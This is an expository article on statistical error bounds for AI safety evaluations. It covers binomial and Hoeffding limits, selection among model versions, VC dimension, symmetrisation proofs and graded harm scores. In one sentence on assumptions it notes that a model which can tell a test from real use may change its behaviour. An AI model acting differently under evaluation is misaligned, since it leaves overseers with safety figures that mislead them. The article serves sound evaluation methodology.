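# Error bounds for safety evaluations whose test items are not an independent random sample

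## What a safety evaluation estimates and what an error bound promises

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something harmful. Evaluators give the system a finite set of prompts, conversations or tasks. A judge, which may be a person, a program or a second model, marks each response as a pass or a failure, and the evaluators report the share of failures. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. The figure describes only the cases in the test, but people want to use it to make claims about the much larger set of conversations the system will have with its users.

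Statistical learning theory, the part of statistics and computer science that deals with inference from a sample to new cases, offers error bounds for this step. An error bound, or generalisation bound, limits how far the failure rate on the test can be from the failure rate in the larger population, except with a small, stated probability. The standard bounds hold when the test cases are an independent random sample of that population, which they rarely are in safety evaluations. Experts write test cases by hand, red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) keep the prompts that worked, and one template may produce dozens of cases. To work out which guarantees still hold for such test sets, one has to know how the bounds work in the simple case and which steps of the calculation depend on independent random sampling.

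### Items, losses and risk

An *item* is one prompt, conversation or task that evaluators give to the model as a test case. The *target population*, P, is the distribution of situations that the safety claim is about. The *selection distribution*, Q, is the distribution from which the evaluators drew their items. For example, P might cover all the conversations that an assistant's users will start next year, while Q depends on how the evaluators collected a thousand prompts.

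Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, describe a single trial as a chain of three steps. An item comes up, the model produces an output (possibly at random), and the judge turns the two into a number. That number is the *loss*, ℓ. In the simplest case it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise; a graded harm score between 0 and 1 is also possible. The *risk*, R, is the average loss over the target population, and the *empirical risk*, R̂, is the average loss over the n test items:

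R = E[ℓ], with the item from P and the reply from the model

R̂ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Evaluators observe R̂ and want to know R. Both are defined in terms of the judge. A stricter judge that flags borderline replies produces a higher R for the same model, so a bound on R covers only what the judge counts, which may or may not be the harm people worry about.

Most of the calculations that follow use one example. Evaluators test an assistant for unsafe replies on n = 1,000 items, with one reply per item, and want an upper limit on R at 95% confidence. If the judge marks 10 replies as unsafe, R̂ is 1%.

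A difference between P and Q can invalidate these guarantees, however the bound is calculated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, gives a short argument for this. Suppose the model fails only in a certain region of situations. If Q almost never produces an item from that region and P nearly always does, the test comes out clean even though the model fails nearly every user. A clean result on Q therefore puts no upper limit on the risk under P unless the evaluators can defend some link between Q and P. The simplest link is that Q equals P, which the basic bounds assume.

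### The draw of the items and the draw of the replies

A language model usually samples its replies, so the same item can produce a safe reply on one occasion and an unsafe one on the next. Write r(x) for the probability that the reply to item x is unsafe. The loss on one item then depends on two draws, the evaluator's draw of x and the model's draw of a reply to x. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits each score along this line into the item's mean and a random remainder. The variances add:

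variance of one loss = variance of r(x) across items + average of r(x)(1 − r(x))

For pass/fail losses the two terms always sum to R(1 − R), but the total can be split between them in any proportion. Two assistants could both have a risk of 1%, the first by always failing on one item in a hundred and never on the others, the second by failing with probability 1% on every item. With one reply per item, their failure counts have the same distribution, and the same error bound covers both. If the evaluators instead collect ten replies to each of the 1,000 items, the standard error of R̂ falls from about 0.31% to 0.10% for the second assistant but stays at 0.31% for the first, because its result on a given item is the same every time. Miller works out a case between these extremes, in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second reply per item cuts the variance by a third,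 and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

Which draws count as random depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Only the replies vary when estimating benchmark accuracy, but the items also vary when estimating generalized accuracy, so its intervals are wider. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety claim about deployment needs at least generalized accuracy. Even that may be too little, since the universe of questions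 "similar to those in the benchmark" describes Q, which may not resemble P.

Confusion between the two draws appears in published figures. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The card reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that the judge rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting by prompts gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters for deployment is the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate from the card.

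### Two upper limits for one model

Suppose the evaluators fix one model before they draw the items, and Q equals P. From the results, they compute an upper limit U such that R ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any losses between 0 and 1:

Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The two-sided version, which covers errors in either direction, has twice the right-hand side. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives this version, which holds for every sample size and every distribution of the data. The steps of the proof matter later. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the probability on the left by e^(−λnε) times the expected value of e^(λn(R − R̂)). The items are independent, so that expected value is a product of n factors, one for each item. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8)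 because each loss has mean R and lies in an interval of width 1. The bound is then e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest when λ = 4ε.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin to add to the empirical risk:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 4.9% with ten failures and 3.9% with none.

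The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for pass/fail losses only. Under the same conditions the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with n trials and rate R. Having seen k failures, the evaluators look for the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have probability δ:

Pr(at most k failures in n trials, if the rate is U) = δ

Any rate above U would make so low a count rarer still, so they rule it out. The solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and standard statistical software computes it. For 10 failures in 1,000 the limit is about 1.7%: a model with that risk would produce 17 failures on average, and 10 or fewer in about one test in twenty. For no failures the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

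U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

which is 0.30% in the example. At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

Hoeffding's margin is so much wider because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. A pass/fail loss has its greatest variance, 0.25, when R is one half, and the inequality has to hold there too. At R = 1% the variance is about 0.01, some 25 times smaller. The evaluators would need about 167,000 items for Hoeffding's inequality to give a limit of 0.30% after a test with no failures. Replacing Hoeffding's simpler 2ε² with the exact exponent from the proof removes most of the excess width. The limit for 10 failures drops to about 2.0%, and the limit for none equals the exact binomial one. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded scores, and its proof adapts to weighted losses, where no binomial distribution is available.

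Evaluators should report the exact limit for pass/fail results, especially when a test finds no failures. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, states the rule as "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". Its trial found no false admissions among 20 components, which gives a limit of 13.9%, and it applies that limit only to the kinds of component it sampled. Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57% for a run with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives, for a detector of AI-written text, that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 items with no failures. The formula applies only if evaluators set the number of items in advance. If they stop when the results look good, they need a sequential method.

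### What the 95% refers to

In the statement "R ≤ U with probability at least 95%", U is random, while R is a fixed property of the model, the judge and P. If the evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, U would fall below R in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 95% describes this procedure and is not the probability that the model's risk lies below the limit from the one test they ran.

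The difference can be large. Suppose 99 models have a true risk of 0.4%, one has a true risk of 0.1%, and each is tested on 1,000 items. A model with a risk of 0.4% has no failures 1.8% of the time, and only then is its reported limit, 0.30%, below its true risk. The procedure therefore errs in fewer than 2% of all tests, well within its guarantee. But the model with a risk of 0.1% has no failures 37% of the time, and the other 99 together produce 1.8 failure-free results on average, so about 83% of failure-free results belong to models whose risk exceeds the reported limit. The probability that a particular model with no failures is safe depends on the distribution of risk in the pool before the test, which must be known or assumed. With a uniform prior, under which every risk between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that R is below 0.30% after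 1,000 items without a failure. The limit is the same to two decimals, but the 95% is now a probability about this model, and it depends on the prior.

The guarantee applies to R, which is an average, and not to any single situation. A limit of 0.30% is compatible with 3,000 unsafe replies in a million conversations, possibly all on one topic.

### Error bars from the normal approximation

When evaluators of language models report error bars at all, they mostly rely on the central limit theorem rather than either of these bounds. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normal, so they take R̂ ± 1.96·√(R̂(1 − R̂)/n) as a 95% interval. Miller recommended this method in November 2024, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it fails on small test sets. If the model fails on no item, or on every item, the estimated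 standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. If the model fails on very few items, the interval extends below zero. The three researchers found both faults when they computed error bars for real models on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

They also ran simulations, in which they drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated test results for each, and counted how often the intervals contained the truth. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. That may look like a mild defect, but the even spread of rates flatters the method for safety purposes, since only one simulated model in a hundred has a failure rate below 1%. Take a model with a true risk of 0.1% and give it 1,000 items, far more than the "few hundred" of the paper's title. It produces no failures 37% of the time, the interval is then the single point zero, and so the interval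 can contain the truth at most 63% of the time. The number of failures matters here more than the number of items, as the one-sided 95% upper limits for 1,000 items show:

| Failures | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.47% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer two replacements, Bayesian intervals and Wilson's score interval (a corrected normal approximation from 1927), and consider the exact binomial interval wider than necessary. That is reasonable advice for general benchmarks. For an upper limit on a rare failure, however, the exact method's extra width is justified because Wilson's limit can be too low. After 1,000 items with no failures, Wilson's one-sided 95% limit is 0.27%. A model with a true risk of 0.28% would get through such a test without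 a failure 6% of the time, more than the 5% allowed at that confidence level.

### Why the size of the network does not enter

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters in the model. In both proofs, the model is only a rule that gives every item x a failure probability r(x), and the evaluators observe n independent losses with mean R. The same calculation therefore applies to a network with a trillion weights and to a simple lookup table. Wu and colleagues stress that a guarantee for a single distribution depends on independent sampling from it and needs no assumption about the model's structure.

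A large network's ability to memorise its training data matters when someone has used that data to choose the model. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook on selection under uncertainty, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. A developer who trains a network picks one setting of the weights out of an immense number because it did well on the training data, so its score there is partly luck. A guarantee for the chosen network therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, and such uniform bounds can be stated using the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of a class of models. When the evaluators draw fresh items after training is over, the guarantee has to cover only the one model they are testing, and its score is a fair measure of its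 performance.

### Four assumptions

The figures of 4.9%, 1.7% and 0.30% all depend on four assumptions. Ordinary evaluation practice violates each of them.

1. **The items come from P.** This is what gives every loss the mean R. A team that collects prompts it expects to break the model is sampling from a Q of its own making. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries and found an average text similarity of 0.18 within the benchmarks but only 0.057 between benchmarks and queries. The queries came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison leaves open how close the benchmarks are to what real attackers send.

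2. **The items are independent.** Without independence the expected value in Hoeffding's proof does not split into a product, and the failure count is not binomial. An evaluator who fills 50 templates with 20 topics each has 1,000 prompts but far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Miller found that standard errors which allow for such groups can be three times as large as the naive ones.

3. **The model was fixed before the evaluators drew the items.** Otherwise the losses are no longer a fair sample of the model's behaviour, because the items have influenced the model. A developer who runs the same test after every round of fine-tuning and releases the version with the fewest failures breaks this condition. So do the self-improving agents in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which reuse their benchmarks from one revision to the next. Test items that leak into training data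 do the same damage without anyone intending it, and for that reason NIST withholds the data of its new evaluation programme from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

4. **The model behaves on the items as it would in use.** The probability r(x) has to be the same in the test as in deployment. Evaluators often set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero so that their results repeat, while users get replies at a higher setting. Miller gives an example with true/false questions in which this change alone moves the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. A model that can tell a test from real use may shift its behaviour much further, and in whichever direction its training has favoured.

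## One item set, many models: symmetrisation and VC dimension

The limits of 0.30% and 1.7% hold for one model that the developer chose before the evaluators drew the items. But developers usually test several versions on the same 1,000 items, such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), different wordings of the system prompt, or different thresholds for a filter, and report the version with the fewest failures. As with Seldin's archers, part of that version's good score is luck, even if every item is an independent draw from P. The developer therefore needs a uniform bound, one that covers every version it could have picked.

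### A finite list of models

Suppose a developer runs 50 models on 1,000 items and reports one that had no failures. A single model with a risk of 0.4% has no failures 1.8% of the time. If all 50 models have that risk and fail independently, at least one has no failures in 60% of such evaluations, and a reported limit of 0.30% is then wrong.

The usual correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The evaluators allow each of K models an error probability of δ/K, so the total stays at δ. After a test with no failures, the exact binomial limit becomes

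U = 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n)

which is 0.69% for 50 models and 1,000 items. The same replacement in Hoeffding's inequality widens the margin from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Both grow only with the logarithm of K. A list of a million models would still give a limit of 1.7% for any of them that had no failures.

The evaluators can divide δ unequally. Seldin proves a weighted version, known as the Occam's razor bound, that gives each model its own share. A developer who expects to release the last of the 50 checkpoints could give it half of the 5% and spread the other half over the remaining 49. With no failures, the last checkpoint's limit would be 0.37%, and any other checkpoint's would be 0.76%. The developer has to set the shares before seeing any results.

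The union bound holds however the different models' failures are related, but it is often looser than necessary. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on much the same items. If all 50 failed on exactly the same items, there would be only one chance of a lucky result, and the limit of 0.30% would still be correct. K must count every version the developer tried, including unreported ones. The list of versions must also exist before the first result comes in. A developer who builds each new version in response to the last score has no such list and needs other methods.

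Evaluators can also avoid the correction by choosing a model on 500 of the items and testing only that model on the other 500. If it has no failures there, its limit is 0.60%, slightly lower than the 0.69% from the union bound. With no failures in either case, splitting in half gives the lower limit whenever K is greater than 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. But a choice based on 500 items is less reliable, and the chosen model may well have failures on the second half.

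### Counting patterns instead of models

The union bound gives no limit for an infinite list, and some ordinary lists are infinite. For example, a filter might give every prompt a harm score and block those at or above a threshold, which can be any real number. Around 1970, Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked on this problem using the fact that a finite test can have only finitely many results. Two thresholds that block the same test prompts get the same result, so the test gives no reason to prefer either one.

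The *growth function* G(n) is the largest number of distinct pass/fail patterns that a class of models can produce on n items. Each item has two possible outcomes, so G(n) is at most 2ⁿ. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set of items on which the class can produce every pattern, or equivalently the largest n with G(n) = 2ⁿ. Other sets of d items may not allow every pattern.

If every test prompt is harmful, a failure of the filter is a prompt it lets through. As the threshold rises, the filter misses no prompts at first, then the lowest-scoring prompt, then the two lowest, and so on, which gives n + 1 patterns on n prompts. A single prompt can be blocked or missed, depending on the threshold. With two prompts, no threshold blocks the lower-scoring one and misses the higher-scoring one, so the VC dimension is 1.

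*Sauer's lemma* links the two quantities. For a class with VC dimension d,

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. When n is at least d, the sum is at most (en/d)^d. So the number of patterns doubles with each new item only up to d items, and after that it grows no faster than a power of n. A linear filter, which blocks a prompt when a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold, has a VC dimension one greater than the number of features. With three features it can produce at most about 670 billion patterns on 2,000 items, out of 2²⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ones, a number with 603 digits.

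Seldin proves the lemma by setting one item aside. Let B(n,d) be the largest possible number of patterns on n items if no d + 1 of the items show every combination. Remove the last item from each pattern. Some of the shortened patterns came from one full pattern, and others came from two, which differed only on the last item. Counting every shortened pattern once gives at most B(n−1,d). Those that came from two full patterns need a second count. They cannot show every combination on any d items, because together with the last item, on which both results occur, that would make d + 1. There are therefore at most B(n−1,d−1) of them, and

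B(n,d) ≤ B(n−1,d) + B(n−1,d−1)

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and the sum of binomial coefficients follows from it by induction.

Some classes have infinite VC dimension. A filter that blocks whatever is on a list of any length, for example, can produce every pattern on any number of items. Its developer can put the 1,000 test prompts on the list and get a perfect score with no protection against anything else. Seldin shows that no uniform bound can help with such classes. If a population has 2n equally likely situations and coin tosses decided the right answers, a test of n items covers at most half of the situations. Some model in the class is right on all of those but can do no better than guess on the rest, so for every n its risk averages at least 25% although its empirical risk is zero.

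Counting patterns requires each model to have a definite result on each item. If models sample their replies, one can treat the item and the random numbers behind the reply as a single draw, and count patterns over these pairs.

### The proof by symmetrisation

With the growth function in place of K, Seldin derives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

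R ≤ R̂ + √( 8 ln(2G(2n)/δ) / n )

Two models with the same pattern on the n test items can have very different risks, because the risk depends on the whole population. The union bound therefore cannot be applied directly to those patterns. Symmetrisation solves this by replacing the risk with the failure rate on a second sample, so that the calculation involves only 2n items, on which the class has at most G(2n) patterns.

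**Step 1: a second sample.** Imagine n further items, and write R̂′ for a model's failure rate on them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the usual name, "ghost sample", by the fact that nobody has to draw it. Suppose that some model in the class has a risk at least ε above its empirical risk. Which model that is depends on the real items but not on the imaginary ones. On the second sample it therefore counts as a model fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality for a single model applies. With probability at least one half, R̂′ is no more than ε/2 below R, and so at least ε/2 above R̂. Hence

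Pr(some model has R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · Pr(some model has R̂′ − R̂ ≥ ε/2)

provided that e^(−nε²/2) is at most one half. When it is larger, the final bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is true anyway. This step needs a second sample that is independent of the first, with items that are independent of one another and have an average loss of R. It doesn't matter yet whether the real items are independent of one another.

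In **Step 2**, we pair each real item with the imaginary item in the same position. We then toss a coin for each pair and swap its two items if the coin shows heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the coins as determining which item of each pair belongs to which sample. If the two items in a pair have the same distribution and the pairs are independent, the swaps don't change the joint distribution of the 2n items, so the probability on the right-hand side above stays the same. This is where the proof needs the real test items to be independent.

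**Step 3: Hoeffding's inequality for one pattern.** Hold the 2n items fixed, so that only the coins are random. For any one model, R̂′ − R̂ is an average of n terms. A term is zero if the model has the same result on both items of the pair, and otherwise it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average reaches ε/2 is at most e^(−nε²/8). This step requires only that the coins be independent, and nothing about the evaluation can violate that because the coins are part of the proof.

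**Step 4: the union over patterns.** Models with the same pattern on the 2n items have the same R̂ and the same R̂′, whatever the coins show. One representative of each pattern is enough, and there are at most G(2n) of them. The union bound multiplies the probability from step 3 by G(2n), and step 1 contributes a factor of 2:

Pr(some model has R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · G(2n) · e^(−nε²/8)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The count is valid only if the class was fixed before anyone saw the items.

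Seldin's own version of step 2 shuffles all 2n items together and deals them into two halves, which requires all of them to have the same distribution. Swapping within pairs doesn't require this. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) includes a symmetrisation lemma for independent items that each have their own distribution, P₁ to Pₙ. Each item's imaginary partner comes from the same distribution as the item, so swapping the two doesn't change their joint distribution. The bound then covers the average risk over P₁ to Pₙ. If evaluators draw 500 items at random from a red-team archive and 500 from user logs, they get a valid bound for an equal mixture of the two, even if the mixture in deployment is different.

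The independence assumption is harder to drop. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, claims that the standard VC bounds hold in exactly the same form for dependent items. His version of step 1 is correct, because step 1 only requires the imaginary items to be independent of one another, and they can be even if the real ones are not. For the swap, he argues that the difference between the losses in a pair has a symmetric distribution, so multiplying it by a random sign leaves that distribution unchanged. This is true of each pair separately, but the random signs can change the joint distribution of the differences across all pairs.

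A simple case refutes the claim. Suppose the evaluators draw one item and copy it 1,000 times, and the class consists of a single model with a risk of 50%. The model is equally likely to fail on all the copies or on none. Half the time, therefore, its empirical risk is zero, 50 percentage points below its risk, whereas Lauer's formula allows a gap of more than 17 points at most 5% of the time. The proof breaks down at the swap. When the model fails on the copied item, it fails on the real item in every pair, so all the nonzero differences have the same sign, and random signs would not preserve that pattern. The same example answers an exercise that Seldin sets his readers. A thousand rewordings of one prompt come close to this extreme. A valid proof for such items has to swap whole groups of related items at a time.

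### Tighter bounds for rare failures

Step 3 treats every pair as if the coin made a difference, but swapping two items changes nothing if the model passed on both. A model that fails on 20 of the 2,000 items has at most 20 pairs in which the coin matters. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, use this to prove bounds on the *relative deviation*, in which they divide the gap between risk and empirical risk by a root of the risk. In the most useful case it is the square root:

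Pr(some model has (R − R̂)/√(R + τ) > ε) ≤ 4 · G(2n) · e^(−nε²/4)

The constant τ can be any positive number and only prevents division by zero. The square root is a natural scale because the standard deviation of R̂ is close to √(R/n) when failures are rare. The bound on the gap is therefore one tenth as large for a model with a risk of 1% as for a model that always fails. A companion inequality, with R̂ in the denominator, limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk. Both inequalities also hold with the average number of patterns on 2n random items instead of the maximum number, G(2n).

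To turn this into an upper limit, write

A = ln(4G(2n)/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, and with τ shrunk to zero, R − R̂ is at most 2√(R·A) for every model in the class. This is a quadratic inequality in √R. Solving it and simplifying gives

R ≤ R̂ + 2√(R̂·A) + 4A

For a model with no failures, only 4A remains. Apart from the slow growth of the logarithm, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like the bound from the rule of three, while the margin from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

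A perfect score allows a more direct argument. Suppose a model fails on k of the 2n items, each in a different pair. It passes every item in the real sample only if all k coin flips put the failures in the imaginary sample, which has probability 2^(−k). *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses these random swaps in a lemma to show that the probability of no failures in the real sample and a failure rate above ε/2 in the imaginary one is at most the number of patterns times 2^(−nε/2). With the factor of 2 from step 1, this gives a limit about a third lower than 4A.

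Bounds on relative deviations were in use long before 2013. Vapnik's book of 1998 contains one, and Anthony and Shawe-Taylor had published an improved constant in 1993. But Cortes and colleagues found that the proofs had a gap at the first step. When the gap is measured relative to √R, the proof needs the second sample to show a failure rate at least as high as the risk, and this must happen with a probability that doesn't shrink to nothing. The count of failures in the second sample is binomial, so the proof depends on this statement:

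Pr(X ≥ np) > 1/4, if X is binomial with n trials and rate p > 1/n

The condition on p is necessary, even though one might expect a count to reach its average fairly often. When the rate is far below 1/n, reaching the average requires at least one failure, and there is usually none. The value 1/4 cannot be raised either. With two items and a rate just above one half, the average is just above 1, so the count reaches it only if the model fails on both items, which has a probability barely above 1/4.

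Earlier authors had used the statement without proof, and the only attempted proof that Cortes and colleagues found in the machine-learning literature, from 2005, didn't cover the general case. Greenberg and Mohri supplied the proof in *Tight Lower Bound on the Probability of a Binomial Exceeding its Expectation* (2013). The factor 4 in the bound comes from the 1/4. Cortes and colleagues repaired two other faults. The first was that the denominator in Vapnik's form of the inequality could be zero, which is the reason for τ. The second was that they could find no full proof of the companion inequality, which doesn't follow from the first inequality by symmetry.

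Later work has proved the missing statement in other ways. *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds* (2017) gives an elementary proof that the count strictly exceeds its average with probability at least 1/4, even for rates somewhat below 1/n. Pinelis (2021), in *Best lower bound on the probability of a binomial exceeding its expectation*, showed that ln(4/3)/n, or about 0.29/n, is the lowest rate from which this holds in general. The older one-sided bounds for pass/fail losses are therefore true, although the original argument for them had a gap.

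### A filter threshold chosen on the test items

To set the threshold for the earlier harm-score filter, a team uses 1,000 harmful prompts drawn independently from the harmful requests the filter will face. The team picks the highest threshold that still blocks all 1,000, so that the filter blocks as few harmless requests as possible. What share of harmful requests will the filter miss in use?

The team picked the threshold by looking at the items, so the limit for a single fixed model doesn't apply automatically. The VC dimension is 1, and on 2,000 items, 1,000 real and 1,000 imaginary, the thresholds produce at most 2,001 patterns. The relative deviation bound for a model with no failures gives

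4 · ln(4 · 2,001 / 0.05) / 1,000 = 4.8%

The general bound from the symmetrisation proof gives a limit of 30% for the same result, so taking account of the rarity of failures lowers the limit by a factor of six. The random-swap argument lowers it further, to 3.3%.

Even this limit is much looser than the data justify. A computer that stores the threshold as a 32-bit number can represent at most 2³² thresholds, about 4.3 billion. A plain union bound over them gives a limit of 2.5% without any VC theory. The constants in the symmetrisation proof therefore loosen the limit more here than including billions of needless candidates does.

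Thresholds also have a bound of their own. For a filter that misses everything below t, the risk is the share of the population with scores below t, and the empirical risk is the same share in the sample. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the two shares are close for all values of t at once, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) states the margin as

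√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 items. This covers errors in both directions. The one-sided version has 1/δ in place of 2/δ and gives 3.9 points, exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one threshold fixed in advance. In other words, the team pays nothing for its freedom to choose among infinitely many thresholds. The general symmetrisation bound would need about 84,000 prompts to reach the same margin.

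The saving comes from treating all the thresholds together instead of adding up separate probabilities for different patterns. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) follows the share of sample scores below t as t moves down from the top of the scale. From this share it constructs a quantity whose expected value is 1 at every t and whose expected change, given its path so far, is always zero. Doob's maximal inequality bounds the probability that such a quantity exceeds a given level at any t. The argument works because the thresholds lie in a single order, and a general class of VC dimension 1 may not have such a convenient order.

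For the team's particular rule, an exact answer exists. The highest threshold that blocks every test prompt is the lowest score in the sample. Its risk exceeds ε only if none of the 1,000 prompts falls among the lowest-scoring share ε of the population, which has probability (1 − ε)^1000. (This assumes that ties between scores are negligible.) The limit is then 0.30%, the same as for a threshold that the team had fixed before the test. If the team decides in advance to allow exactly ten misses, the same reasoning leads to the exact binomial limit for ten failures, 1.7%. If it looks at the scores first and then decides how many misses to accept, it needs a bound that covers all thresholds. The limits at 95% confidence are:

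| Bound on the share of harmful prompts missed | None of 1,000 missed | 10 missed | 100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrisation with Hoeffding's inequality | 30% | 31% | 40% |
| Relative deviation | 4.8% | 8.0% | 22% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, one-sided | 3.9% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| Exact, with the number of misses fixed in advance | 0.30% | 1.7% | 11.7% |

The two general bounds still apply when the problem changes. If the team adds harmless prompts to the test and also counts each one the filter blocks as a failure, a threshold still has VC dimension 1, so the first two rows don't change. The other two rows assume that the risk never falls as the threshold rises, so the team would have to bound the two kinds of error separately.

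For richer classes, the general bounds soon become useless at this sample size. If Sauer's lemma is used to bound the number of patterns, the relative deviation limit after a perfect score on 1,000 items exceeds 100% once the VC dimension reaches 54, which is the dimension of the class of linear filters with 53 features. Developers also build linear filters on the internal activations of language models, which supply thousands of features. A team that fits such a filter to its test items gets no guarantee from VC theory, but it can still test the finished filter on 1,000 fresh prompts. If the filter blocks them all, the limit is again 0.30%.

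## Graded harm scores and pseudo-dimension

Many safety evaluations grade replies instead of passing or failing them. A judge might give 0.3 to a reply that explains how to pick a lock and 1 to working instructions for a weapon. Hoeffding's inequality covers such scores if the model and the scoring rule were settled before the test. If the team chose either after seeing results, it needs a uniform bound, and counting pass/fail patterns no longer provides one directly. A score can be any number from 0 to 1, so even one item has infinitely many possible results. In 1984 the statistician David Pollard addressed this problem by comparing the scores with thresholds.

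### Shattering with thresholds

The *pseudo-dimension* of a family of scoring functions is the counterpart of the VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest m for which the family *shatters* some set of m items. The family shatters items x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds y₁, …, yₘ, called *witnesses*, such that for each of the 2ᵐ ways to divide the items into two groups, some function in the family scores every item in the first group above its threshold and every item in the second group at or below its threshold. Each item may have its own threshold, but the thresholds must stay the same for all 2ᵐ divisions.

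Suppose a judge rates replies for violence and for illegality, each from 0 to 1, and the harm score is a times the first rating plus b times the second, where the weights a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. An item with ratings (1, 0) then scores a, and an item with ratings (0, 1) scores b. With both thresholds at 0.5, weights (a, b) of (0.7, 0.7) put both items above the threshold, (0.7, 0.3) only the first, (0.3, 0.7) only the second, and (0.3, 0.3) neither. Since all four patterns are possible, this family of scores shatters the two items.

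A third item with ratings (1, 1) has score a + b. If its threshold is 1 or less, no weights can put the first two scores above 0.5 and keep the third at or below its threshold. If its threshold is more than 1, no weights can put the third score above it and keep the first two at or below 0.5. Changing the first two thresholds doesn't help, because the third score is always the sum of the other two.

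The same argument works for any number of weights. With k ratings per item, the ratings of any k + 1 items satisfy a linear equation. Their scores satisfy the same equation, which rules out at least one division, so the pseudo-dimension is at most k. Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* states the general theorem that a vector space of functions has a pseudo-dimension equal to its ordinary dimension. Fixing the sum of the weights removes one dimension, so the two-rating family with b = 1 − a cannot shatter two items.

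The pseudo-dimension does not depend on the units of the score. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) notes in a proof that it stays the same when one multiplies all scores by a positive constant or adds a constant to them.

### From average scores to failure rates

An average score can be written in terms of failure rates. For a loss between 0 and 1,

R = ∫₀¹ Pr(ℓ > t) dt

and R̂ is the same integral with the share of test items that score above t in place of the probability. For example, three items with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 have an average of 0.6. All of them score above t until t reaches 0.2, two thirds of them until 0.6, and one third until 1, and the area under these steps is 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.6.

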